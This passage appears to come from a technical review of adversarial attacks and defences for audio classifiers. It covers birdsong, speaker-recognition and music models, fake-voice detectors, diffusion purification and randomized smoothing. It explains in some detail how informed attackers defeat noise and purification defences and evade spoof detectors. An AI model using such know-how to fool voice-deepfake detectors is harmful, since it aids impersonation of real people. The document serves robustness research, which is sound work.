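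Suppose a species sings in two of five clips. The network scores those two clips 0.8 and 0.6, and the other three 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The correct clips rank first and second, so the average precision is 1. An attack then lowers the scores of the correct clips by 0.2 and raises the others by 0.2. The correct clips now rank second and fourth. The share of correct clips is 1/2 in the top two and 2/4 in the top four, so the average precision falls to 0.5.

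The performance robustness score (PRS) compares precision with and without the attack:

PRS = min(1, exp(1 − clean cmAP / attacked cmAP)).

If the species in the example were the only one, the PRS would be exp(1 − 2), or 0.37. Because of the exponential, PRS falls faster than precision. A network keeps 1 / (1 − ln PRS) of its clean cmAP, so one with a PRS of 0.10 still keeps about 30%.

A PRS of almost zero also doesn't mean that cmAP is zero. A random ranking gives a species an average precision close to the share of clips that contain it. If an attack reduced a network's cmAP from 0.42 to 0.05, the level of a random ranking, the PRS would be 0.0006.

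### Higher precision on field recordings

Loss-based training raised the mean cmAP over the seven unattacked test sets from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet. Embedding-based training raised it to 0.39 for ConvNeXt and 0.41 for AudioProtoPNet.

Heinrich and colleagues trained each model five times and evaluated the run with the lowest validation loss, so the results don't show how much precision varies between runs. But precision rose fairly consistently with loss-based training, increasing in 11 of the 14 combinations of network and test set, staying the same in two and falling in one.

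Other measures improved less. The share of clips whose top-scoring species was present rose from 56% to 57% for ConvNeXt and from 54% to 57% for AudioProtoPNet. On recordings from the High Sierra Nevada, ConvNeXt's share fell from 61% to 53%, even though its cmAP rose slightly.

The input perturbations may explain only part of the higher precision. Heinrich and colleagues chose ε by comparing five values on recordings from the Powdermill Nature Reserve, which they kept separate from the seven test sets. The table gives clean cmAP on the Powdermill recordings after loss-based training.

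| Training budget | ConvNeXt | AudioProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| ε = 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| ε = 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| ε = 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| ε = 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Adversarial training at ε = 0.001 gave about two thirds of the improvement it gave at ε = 0.1. At every ε, it also perturbed the network's weights and added random noise to them. Either of these could improve performance on new recordings by itself. Training with both the weight perturbation and the noise, but with ε = 0, would show how much the input perturbations add.

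### Why new recording conditions might favour adversarial training

In the earlier example of two bird species, a classifier that averaged the faint cues was 97.7% accurate, and one that used only the loud cue was 90% accurate. If the faint cues came from the equipment used to make the training recordings, and they disappear on a forest sensor while the loud cue survives, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 50% and the second's stays at 90%. Adversarial training favours the loud cue, so in this example it would lower accuracy by 7.7 points on familiar recordings and raise it by 40 points on new ones.

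Heinrich and colleagues report precision only for field recordings, so their results don't show whether adversarial training lowers accuracy on recordings like those in the training set.

If this explanation is right, adversarial training should help most where the test recordings differ most from the training recordings. Heinrich and colleagues measured this difference with embeddings from Perch v2, a separate bird-sound network. They computed the Fréchet distance between the training and test embeddings for each species, then averaged the distances across species. With a single feature, this distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the training clips have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the test clips have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10.

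The table lists the test sets from largest to smallest distance. Each gain is the change in clean cmAP relative to ordinary training, averaged over the two networks.

| Test set | Distance | Gain, loss-based | Gain, embedding-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basin | 10,925 | +0.065 | +0.045 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 9,368 | +0.045 | +0.025 |
| NIPS4Bplus | 8,724 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| Sierra Nevada | 7,974 | +0.040 | +0.015 |
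| Sapsucker Woods | 7,945 | +0.070 | +0.040 |
| Hawaii | 7,692 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 7,621 | +0.025 | −0.005 |

The rank correlation between distance and gain is 0.75 for embedding-based training and 0.43 for loss-based training. With only seven test sets, unrelated rankings would produce correlations at least this strong in either direction about 7% and 35% of the time, respectively. The pattern fits the explanation but could be due to chance.

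The Sapsucker Woods test set had the largest gain from loss-based training despite a fairly small distance. NIPS4Bplus had the third-largest distance but hardly any gain, perhaps because the ordinary networks already reached a cmAP of 0.68 on it.

### Little protection against PGD

Heinrich and colleagues tested robustness with ten-step PGD from one random start. Their loss attack raises the classification loss, and their embedding attack pushes the perturbed clip's embedding away from that of the clean clip. The table gives the mean PRS over the seven test sets.

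| Network and training | Loss attack, ε = 0.001 | Loss attack, ε = 0.01 | Loss attack, ε = 0.05 | Embedding attack, ε = 0.01 | Embedding attack, ε = 0.05 | Embedding attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| ConvNeXt, embedding-based | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| ConvNeXt, loss-based | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
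| AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| AudioProtoPNet, embedding-based | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| AudioProtoPNet, loss-based | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Under the loss attack with ε = 0.01, loss-based training raised PRS from 0.02 to 0.10 for ConvNeXt and from 0.03 to 0.15 for AudioProtoPNet. These scores imply that ConvNeXt kept roughly 30% of its clean cmAP instead of 20%, and AudioProtoPNet kept 35% instead of 22%. These shares are approximate because each PRS is an average over seven test sets. At ε = 0.05, half the training budget, every network's PRS was below 0.01.

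The embedding attack overstates the robustness gained from loss-based training because it misses some perturbations that ruin the classification. At ε = 0.05, the training raised AudioProtoPNet's PRS from 0.02 to 0.56 under this attack, but the loss attack found such perturbations within the same budget.

Embedding attacks are more informative about AudioProtoPNet's explanations. In a targeted attack, Heinrich and colleagues pushed each clip's embedding towards a randomly chosen prototype, which could make the explanation include a sound that is not in the clip. They combined PRS with a score for the embedding's robustness to this attack. At ε = 0.1, loss-based training raised the combined score from 0.27 to 0.65, so the network's explanations were harder to manipulate, at least with this attack.

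### Single-step training as a possible cause

Adversarial training should protect a network against perturbations up to roughly the size used in training, so a collapse at half that size needs an explanation. An obvious candidate is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks remains vulnerable to PGD. Heinrich and colleagues didn't test for it, but two speaker-recognition experiments compared single-step and multi-step training directly.

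Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, trained a small convolutional network to tell apart 251 people reading English aloud. They attacked the waveform with ε = 0.002, which gave an SNR of about 30 dB. Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training*, used the same dataset, type of network and ε, but a different training schedule. Both studies mixed clean and perturbed clips in adversarial training.

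| Experiment and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jati and colleagues, ordinary | 94% | 25% | 0% |
| Jati and colleagues, FGSM | 82% | 20% | 0% |
| Jati and colleagues, ten-step PGD | 92% | 73% | 43% |
| Pal and colleagues, ordinary | 99.6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Pal and colleagues, FGSM | 97.6% | 57.0% | 9.6% |
| Pal and colleagues, ten-step PGD | 97.3% | 88.8% | 75.6% |

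Jati and colleagues tested their networks with 100-step PGD, and Pal and colleagues used 40-step PGD. In both experiments, FGSM training gave little or no protection against PGD at the perturbation budget used in training, while PGD training gave a great deal. Single-step training is therefore the best-supported explanation for the birdsong results, but it has not been tested on birdsong. The speaker results may not carry over, because those networks were trained without TRADES or weight perturbation, either of which might prevent this failure.

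Running FGSM with ε = 0.1 on the trained bird networks would be a quick check. If they withstood FGSM but failed under PGD, single-step training would be the likely cause. Training one bird network with ten-step PGD would be a better but slower test.

Pal and colleagues describe another weakness of attacks that use the label. The perturbation depends on the correct label, so a network can learn to predict the label from the perturbation instead of the voice. This label leaking can't explain all of the birdsong results. Embedding-based training computes its perturbations without labels, yet networks trained this way scored even lower under the loss attack.

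### Budget size, overlapping birds and unfamiliar clips

The perturbation budget may also have been too large. In Heinrich and colleagues' experiments, ε = 0.1 lets an attacker change each cell by about 1.3 on the original logarithmic scale, which was probably in decibels. If a distant call is 3 dB louder than the background, the attacker can lower the call and raise the background until the difference is only 0.4 dB. No classifier can be expected to recognise such a call reliably.

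With ε = 0.01, however, the difference would still be 2.7 dB. An attack this small shouldn't hide the call, so masking doesn't explain why PRS was only 0.10 to 0.15. The large training budget might explain it indirectly, if networks trained on such large perturbations learned little about smaller ones. Heinrich and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 because it gave the best clean precision, and they report no robustness scores for networks trained at other budgets.

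There is some evidence from speaker recognition that large budgets can make adversarial training fail. According to *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021), training with ε = 0.001 protected a speaker-recognition system against iterative attacks up to that budget. Larger training budgets extended the protection but lowered performance on clean recordings unacceptably. PGD training with ε above 0.01 did not converge. After FGSM training with ε = 0.1, the system did better on attacked recordings than on clean ones. These budgets use different units from the birdsong budgets, so only the overall pattern can be compared.

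Recordings with several species may be harder to protect. To fool a classifier that picks one label, an attacker needs to push one wrong score above the correct one. Average precision depends on the order of all the clips, and the attacker can lower the scores of present species while raising those of absent ones. In the earlier example, shifts of 0.2 halved the average precision. The training loss that Heinrich and colleagues used gives little weight to absent species with low scores, which may have made those scores easier for attacks to raise. Nobody has tested this explanation on these networks. Repeating the training and attack on clips with a single species would show whether the number of labels matters.

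The change in recording conditions could also weaken robustness. Adversarial training perturbed clear recordings, but the attacks perturbed noisy field recordings. Attacking Xeno-Canto recordings held back from training would show whether the networks are robust on recordings like those used in training but lose that robustness on field recordings.

### What protected speaker recognition

PGD training worked in both speaker experiments, but much better in the one by Pal and colleagues. Their defended network kept 76% accuracy under attack, compared with 43% for the one trained by Jati and colleagues. The number of attack steps can't explain much of this gap, because the accuracy of Jati and colleagues' network fell only from 48% under 10 steps to 45% under 20 and 43% under 100.

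The training schedules differed more. Jati and colleagues trained for 30 passes through the data with Adam, while Pal and colleagues trained for 200 passes using SGD with momentum. Ma and colleagues found that ordinary training on speech commands produced more robust models with SGD than with Adam, so the choice of optimiser may have affected the results. The robust accuracy reported for "PGD training" therefore depends heavily on details that the term doesn't specify.

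PGD training lowered clean accuracy by about two points in both experiments, which is at the low end of the range for robust image classifiers. The training and test recordings came from the same speakers and the same collection, so these experiments are a fairer test of the predicted drop in accuracy than the birdsong experiment.

The PGD-trained network of Jati and colleagues was much less robust to a different type of perturbation, keeping only 9% accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack that minimises the ℓ2 norm. Because this attack has no fixed budget, the SNR matters more than the success rate. Jati and colleagues report an average SNR of about 75 dB, but this figure doesn't show how much louder the perturbation had to be for the defended network. At 75 dB, saving the recording as a 16-bit file could remove or distort much of the perturbation.

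Training on random noise didn't protect against attacks. When Jati and colleagues added white noise on the scale of the attack budget to the training data, clean accuracy rose from 94% to 95%, but accuracy fell from 25% to 17% under FGSM and stayed at zero under PGD. They also tried penalising large changes in the network's output after small changes to the input. This raised clean accuracy to 96% but again gave no protection against PGD. Accuracy on clean recordings can therefore improve without making a model more robust to attack, much as it did with birdsong.

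Pal and colleagues also trained a network on feature scattering, which moves the internal features of perturbed clips away from those of clean clips, much like embedding-based training. The results show how misleading such an attack can be as a test:

| Training | Accuracy under feature scattering | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77.5% | 9.6% | 12.4% |
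| Feature scattering | 96.5% | 53.2% | 32.5% |
| Ten-step PGD | 96.4% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Combined method | 96.7% | 78.8% | 78.5% |

All three test attacks ran for 40 steps with the same perturbation budget as in training. Even FGSM training would appear to work well if feature scattering were the only test. Heinrich and colleagues' embedding attack probably overstates robustness in the same way.

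The combined method in the last row adds feature scattering and a third objective to PGD training, and gains about three percentage points. Pal and colleagues checked this network for signs of gradient masking. PGD did more damage than FGSM, attacks computed on other networks did less damage than white-box attacks, and accuracy approached zero at large budgets. These results make gradient masking less likely, but the tests didn't include an attack designed for this defence.

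Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used adaptive attacks in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*. They compared 22 ways of transforming the input, alone and with adversarial training, under four white-box and three black-box attacks. According to the project's web page, SpeakerGuard, they ran adaptive and non-adaptive attacks with the same settings, which can show how much a defence depends on the attacker not knowing about it.

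The best combination was adversarial training with a new transformation of the acoustic features. Attackers with full knowledge of the system needed about a hundred times as much effort as against adversarial training alone, and accuracy was 13.62% higher. Testing against such attackers gives stronger evidence than testing with standard PGD, although a later attack might still find a weakness in the new transformation. Other transformations didn't necessarily improve on adversarial training.

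### Music models that name their reasons

Adversarial training may not be the only way to make an audio model rely on more robust cues. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, compared adversarial training with a network that first rates musical qualities people can understand. The task was to predict eight emotion ratings, such as tension and tenderness, for excerpts from film soundtracks. Because the ratings are numbers rather than class labels, the attack is designed to increase the prediction error.

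Hoedt and colleagues used three designs:

- A direct network predicts emotions straight from the spectrogram.
- An interpretable network first predicts seven qualities, including melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and computes the emotions from them with a linear layer.
- A control network has the same narrow layer of seven values but learns only from the emotion ratings, so the values need not mean anything to a listener.

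They also trained adversarial versions of the direct and control networks, adding perturbed examples in every fifth pass through the data. They trained each of the five versions ten times, each time with different random starting weights. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings on clean music, with the standard deviation over the runs.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
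|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Control | 0.70 ± 0.02 | 0.66 ± 0.03 |
| Interpretable | 0.67 ± 0.02 | Not in the main comparison |

Adversarial training lowered the correlation by 0.06 for the direct network and 0.04 for the control. The mean absolute error on clean music stayed between 0.10 and 0.11 for every network, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The test attack was the basic iterative method with ε = 0.001 and up to 1,000 steps. It increased the error most for the direct and control networks without adversarial training. The error rose much less for the adversarially trained networks, and the interpretable network was about as robust as they were. In preliminary tests, adversarial training made the interpretable network even more robust, but with a greater loss of performance on clean audio.

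Each step was 0.002, twice the budget, so every step moved a value to an edge of its allowed range, which ruled out smaller changes. A finer search might have found larger errors. The SNR was about 32 to 37 dB. Hoedt and colleagues cite earlier work in which listeners could moderately perceive perturbations at around 40 dB, so these perturbations were probably audible.

The interpretable network differed significantly from both undefended networks, with t values of 13.04 and 12.10. The test set had only about 36 excerpts, a tenth of the 360 available. The t-tests had 359 degrees of freedom, which suggests that they treated the ten runs on each excerpt as independent. That would exaggerate the certainty, though the t values are so large that the difference may well remain significant under a stricter analysis.

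It is less clear that interpretability caused the difference. The interpretable network also learned from 5,000 excerpts with ratings of musical qualities, while the others had fewer than 300 training excerpts. The extra data alone could have made it more robust. A fair control would learn seven other properties, with no clear musical meaning, from the same 5,000 excerpts.

The birdsong experiment gives another reason for caution. AudioProtoPNet is also interpretable, but with ordinary training its PRS under the loss attack at ε = 0.01 was 0.03, compared with 0.02 for ConvNeXt. Prototypes and musical qualities are different forms of interpretability, though, and training used human ratings only for the musical qualities.

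### Detectors of fake voices

Voice-spoof detectors decide whether a recording contains a real person's voice or an imitation, such as synthetic speech. Attackers have a motive to fool them, because a detector that mislabels a fake may let someone impersonate a bank customer. Researchers have used adversarial training on these detectors since at least 2020, when Wu and colleagues combined it with a smoothing filter, according to Pal and colleagues.

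Recent attack studies show why developers might want such a defence. *Pitch Imperfect* (2025) describes FGSM attacks on RawNet2, a standard baseline detector, using 2,800 recordings from the public ASVspoof 2021 challenge. The attack needed fewer steps as ε increased to 0.005. The paper recommends that future challenges include attackers who adapt to the detector.

Test budgets for these detectors vary widely. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) uses FGSM with ε from 0.001 to 0.2 and PGD with ε from 0.003 to 0.06. If the waveform runs from −1 to 1, FGSM at ε = 0.2 adds noise with twice the amplitude of speech whose typical amplitude is 0.1. People would hear that noise, so robustness to it would have little practical value. The paper also lists a PGD "step size" of 20, which is hundreds of times the largest PGD budget and is probably the number of steps. Anyone who wants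 to use these attacks in adversarial training would first have to choose a realistic budget and settle what the 20 means.

Developers can also train a detector on changes that recordings undergo in everyday use. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) describe how Resemble AI tests its own detector with combinations of compression, noise, echo and simulated internet calls. One search tries combinations systematically, and another uses reinforcement learning to learn from earlier results which change to try next. Some combinations reliably reversed the detector's verdict while leaving the speech intelligible and the speaker recognisable. The company retrains the detector on what it finds.

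This retraining follows the same principle as adversarial training, but the search needs no gradients and produces changes that could happen to any recording on its way to the detector. The retrained detector may still fail on combinations of changes the search didn't try. Serrano and colleagues similarly found that training face-forgery detectors on one attack often left them vulnerable to another. Müller and colleagues work for the company that sells the detector, so an outside group would need to test the retrained version with a different search.

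## Other defences and provable guarantees

Other defences alter each recording before the network classifies it, to disrupt or remove the perturbation, rather than changing the network's weights as adversarial training does. In a 2023 experiment on spoken digits, one of these defences withstood white-box attacks better than adversarial training did, but it made each classification about ten times slower. Developers can also have the network classify many copies of a recording, each with different random noise added, and choose the most common label. This lets them prove that no sufficiently small perturbation changes the label, but the perturbations covered by such proofs are mostly very quiet.

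### Noise, compression and reverberation

In *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019) tested whether everyday changes to a sound file undo an attack. They reused the perturbed clips from their earlier attacks on five sound-event networks. The attacks were DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and L-BFGS, not FGSM or PGD. The table gives averages over all networks and attacks.

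| Change to the clip | Attacked clips: correct label restored | Attacked clips: attacker's label kept | Clean clips: label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, SNR 20 dB | 73.7% | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| White noise, SNR 40 dB | 63.7% | 31.7% | 2.1% |
| White noise, SNR 60 dB | 17.6% | 81.0% | 0.2% |
| Reverberation of a large hall | 67.1% | 4.1% | 17.2% |
| MP3 at 48 kbit/s | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.0% |
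| MP3 at 128 kbit/s | 15.7% | 83.7% | 0.1% |
| Resampling to 16 kHz and back | 47.9% | 42.4% | 14.2% |

White noise at 20 dB restored the most labels, but it also changed the labels of about one in eight clean clips. Noise at 40 dB seems the better choice, since it restored nearly as many labels and changed those of only 2% of clean clips. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between networks and sounds. Noise at 20 dB restored 98% of labels for the log-mel DenseNet but 59% for VGG13. On VGG13, neither that noise nor reverberation restored the label of any gunshot.

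The perturbations were about 50 dB below the recordings, so noise 20 dB below the recordings had roughly 30 times their amplitude. In a linear classifier, even loud noise could restore at most half of the labels, because a random change is as likely to widen the wrong label's lead as to narrow it. Restoring 74% of the labels suggests that the wrong label often occupies a small region of the input space, with the correct label in most directions around it.

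### An attacker who expects the noise

The attacks in that experiment did not account for the noise. DeepFool, for example, stops just past the decision boundary. An attacker who expects noise can push the input further past the boundary, and the extra distance needed may be surprisingly small.

An attacker can overcome random noise added to a linear classifier's input by making the perturbation slightly larger. For a one-second clip with 16,000 samples and an RMS amplitude of 0.1, noise at an SNR of 20 dB has a standard deviation of 0.01 per sample. Only the noise component perpendicular to the decision boundary affects the label, and it also has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the perturbation moves the clip 0.03 past the boundary, or three standard deviations, the noise restores the correct label about once in 740 attempts. The extra ℓ2 distance of 0.03 corresponds to an SNR of 52 dB,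 which is about a fortieth of the noise's amplitude.

In a real network, the gradient also changes with each draw of the noise. At each PGD step, the attacker therefore computes the gradient for several noisy copies and moves along the average. Suppose the gradient for one sample averages 0.1 over the draws, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single draw gives the wrong sign 42% of the time, while an average over 100 draws does so only 2% of the time. Averaging takes 100 times as many gradient computations, but it gives the attack a stable target, the average loss under noise. Random noise can still make a classifier more robust, but only an attack that averages over the noise can measure by how much.

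An attacker doesn't need averaging to defeat a fixed transformation. In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran PGD against a spoken-digit classifier protected in turn by five such transformations: average smoothing, median smoothing, downsampling, a low-pass filter and a band-pass filter. With ε = 0.002 and 100 steps, accuracy was 1% in every case, the same as with no defence.

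Building the transformation into the network before training may work better. Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks*, added a layer of filters modelled on the auditory cortex to a wake-word detector and attacked the whole network. Its accuracy fell less than an ordinary detector's at the same ℓ∞ budget. However, they used universal perturbations, which must work on every clip and are therefore weaker than perturbations computed for each clip. The new detector also missed 10% of wake words at one false alarm per ten hours, compared with 7% for the ordinary one.

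### Purifying a waveform with a diffusion model

Purification is meant to recover the original sound. Wu and colleagues' AudioPure uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into speech in many small steps, and runs only the last few steps.

AudioPure first adds noise to the waveform x:

xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · z,

where z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱₙ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the number of steps n rises. Under a 200-step schedule that Wu and colleagues give for one of their models, three steps multiply the waveform by 0.9997 and add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024. That is twelve times an attack budget of ε = 0.002, enough to drown the pattern that the attacker computed.

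The diffusion model then estimates the noise in xₙ, removes part of it, and repeats this until it reaches step zero. Because the model learned from unattacked speech, it tends to fill in what the noise hid with ordinary speech rather than the perturbation. The classifier, which needs no retraining, labels the result.

With too few steps, part of the perturbation survives. With too many, the speech itself is lost. The table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD.

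| Attack budget | 1 diffusion step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.002 | 94% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| ε = 0.004 | 76% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| ε = 0.008 | 27% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| ε = 0.016 | 0% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

With ten diffusion steps, accuracy hardly depends on the budget, so most of the errors probably come from the purifier.

### Purification compared with adversarial training

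Wu and colleagues compared AudioPure, using three purification steps, with a network trained on ten-step PGD examples at ε = 0.002. The task was to recognise the ten digits in Speech Commands. The white-box attacker computed gradients through the purifier.

| Test | No defence | Adversarial training | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, ε = 0.002, 10 steps | 3% | 86% | 89% |
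| ℓ∞ PGD, ε = 0.002, 100 steps | 1% | 71% | 84% |
| ℓ2 PGD, ε = 0.253, 100 steps | 0% | 65% | 84% |
| Black-box attack (FAKEBOB) | 21% | 92% | 86% |

The ℓ2 budget is 0.002 × √16,000, which includes every perturbation the ℓ∞ budget allows. For a clip with an RMS amplitude of 0.1, this budget corresponds to an SNR of 34 dB.

AudioPure was 13 points ahead of adversarial training under the longer ℓ∞ attack and 19 points ahead under the ℓ2 attack, but adversarial training did better on clean recordings and against the black-box attack. The comparison used only one adversarial training recipe, and speaker-recognition experiments by Jati and colleagues and by Pal and colleagues show that results depend heavily on the recipe. A better training schedule might have narrowed AudioPure's lead.

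AudioPure is harder to attack correctly than an ordinary network. Wu and colleagues obtained the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards through the denoising steps, and numerical errors in that solution would weaken the attack. They found that accuracy levelled off after about 70 PGD steps and that averaging over more random draws made little difference. Both are good signs, but Talluri recounts how flawed gradients have misled researchers testing similar defences on images.

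Some other defences did worse than adversarial training. With a speech-separation network as a denoiser, accuracy was 1% under 70-step PGD, or 41% after adversarial fine-tuning. Penalising large gradients during training gave at most 18% accuracy. A diffusion model that worked on the spectrogram instead of the waveform matched adversarial training under the 100-step ℓ∞ attack, at 71%. Under the 100-step ℓ2 attack, it reached only 49%, compared with 65% for adversarial training.

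AudioPure took 1.02 seconds for a one-second clip on an Nvidia RTX 3090, too slow for live audio, while the classifier alone took 0.10 seconds. Adversarial training takes about ten times as long as ordinary training, but the finished network runs as fast as one trained the ordinary way.

AudioPure's slow denoising stage may be largely unnecessary. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, ran AudioPure on attacked recordings with and without that stage and found similar error rates, so the added noise provided most of the protection. They then trained a small network to choose the noise for each recording. The network takes about 14 milliseconds per second of audio, and they report that it also improves robustness to attackers who know about it.

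### A later test with informed attackers

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested purification on detectors of fake speech. Their own version first purifies the recording lightly. If this changes the detector's score a lot, the method treats the recording as attacked and purifies it strongly. Otherwise it leaves the recording unaltered, which preserves the faint traces that give away synthetic speech.

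The table gives the equal error rate for one detector, AASIST, under ℓ∞ PGD with ε = 0.005. This is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts the same share of fakes as it rejects of real voices. Chance level is 50%.

| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 64.2% |
| Coarser rounding of samples | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Band-pass filter | 8.8% | 23.3% |
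| Added random noise | 18.8% | 26.7% |
| Diffusion, fixed strength | 9.2% | 26.7% |
| Diffusion, strength chosen per recording | 4.3% | 25.0% |

The error rate rose in every defended case when the attacker knew about the defence. The informed attacker beat Kayhan and Yan's version mainly by keeping the change in score small. The program flagged 93% of attacked fakes when the attacker didn't know about it, but only a third when the attacker did. The informed tests used 120 fake and 120 real recordings, so the differences between 23% and 27% mean little.

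The attack was also modest, with 20 steps and eight random draws per step. To save time, it computed gradients as if each defence left the sound unchanged. The result for the band-pass filter suggests that the attack was too weak. A filter is fixed, so its gradient is easy to compute. Wu and colleagues' PGD reduced accuracy to 1% despite such a filter. The tasks differ, but an attacker using the filter's exact gradient would probably have pushed the error rate well above 23%. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or draws might do more damage.

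Their defence took about 8 seconds for an ordinary recording and 45 seconds for an attacked one on an Nvidia RTX A6000. The experiment did not include adversarial training, so it does not show which approach protects these detectors better.

### From a vote to a guarantee

Every result so far depends on the attack, and a better one could lower it. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that no later attack can overturn. It builds a new classifier from an existing one:

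1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the clip, and classify the noisy copy. Repeat this a hundred times or so, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify thousands of fresh noisy copies, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the candidate's true share of the vote, usually with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate with a certified radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

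Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change the outcome of the vote.

The formula comes from the linear case. If the candidate wins a share p of the noisy copies and the boundary is flat, the clip lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from it. An attacker who moves the clip straight towards the boundary by a distance d reduces the share to

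Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which reaches one half when d equals R. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no other shape of boundary lets the attacker reduce the share faster. The guarantee therefore holds for any network, however irregular.

With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.128. A one-second clip at 16 kHz with an RMS amplitude of 0.1 has an ℓ2 norm of 12.6, so the guarantee covers every perturbation at an SNR of 40 dB or more. It also covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to ε = 0.001, since 0.128 / √16,000 is about 0.001. The noise is as loud as the recording, so the classifier has to recognise sounds at an SNR of 0 dB to achieve this guarantee.

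The number of votes also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is only 0.9993, because a label with that true share would win every vote once in a thousand tries. This limits the radius to 3.2σ. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the limit rises to 3.8σ.

Wu and colleagues certified the digit classifier using 100,000 noisy copies of each clip, with noise of σ = 0.5. The table gives certified accuracy, which is the share of clips that are labelled correctly and have a certified radius at least as large as the one stated.

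| Classifier | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 21% | 12% | 4% | 3% |
| Trained on noisy clips | 49% | 39% | 33% | 14% | 3% |
| Ordinary, after one diffusion denoising step | 45% | 40% | 35% | 21% | 13% |

A network that wasn't trained on noisy clips classifies the noisy copies poorly, so developers need to train it on such clips or denoise the copies. Denoising helped most at the larger radii.

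### Smoothing waveforms and spectrograms

A certificate applies to the representation that receives the noise. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) examined this for audio by certifying a convolutional network on one-second clips from Speech Commands, with 12 classes, and five-second clips from the official folds of ESC-50. In the table, noise is added to the waveform, and certified accuracy is the share of clips classified correctly with a certified radius above zero.

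| σ | Median radius | Speech Commands: certified accuracy | Speech Commands: median SNR | ESC-50: certified accuracy | ESC-50: median SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.008 | 92.25% | 84.0 dB | 68.70% | 91.0 dB |
| 0.005 | 0.016 | 92.55% | 78.0 dB | 68.53% | 85.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 92.65% | 71.9 dB | 68.17% | 78.9 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.064 | 92.10% | 65.9 dB | 65.53% | 72.9 dB |

These accuracies are high because the guarantees cover only very small perturbations. On a recording with an RMS amplitude of 0.1, a perturbation at 66 dB spread equally across all samples changes each one by 0.00005, less than two steps of a 16-bit file. The iterative attacks on undefended sound-event networks mostly needed perturbations at around 50 dB, which have about six times that amplitude.

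Every median radius is 3.2σ, the most that 10,000 votes can certify, so for at least half of the clips the number of votes, not the network, limited the radius. Accuracy on Speech Commands also barely changed as σ rose eightfold, so a larger σ would probably have certified larger radii.

The two datasets have the same median radius at each σ, but their SNRs differ by 7 dB, entirely because their clips differ in length. Park and colleagues gave all clips the same RMS amplitude, so a five-second clip has five times the energy of a one-second clip, or 7 dB more. The same radius is therefore a weaker guarantee for the longer clip, so they recommend reporting the SNR alongside the radius.

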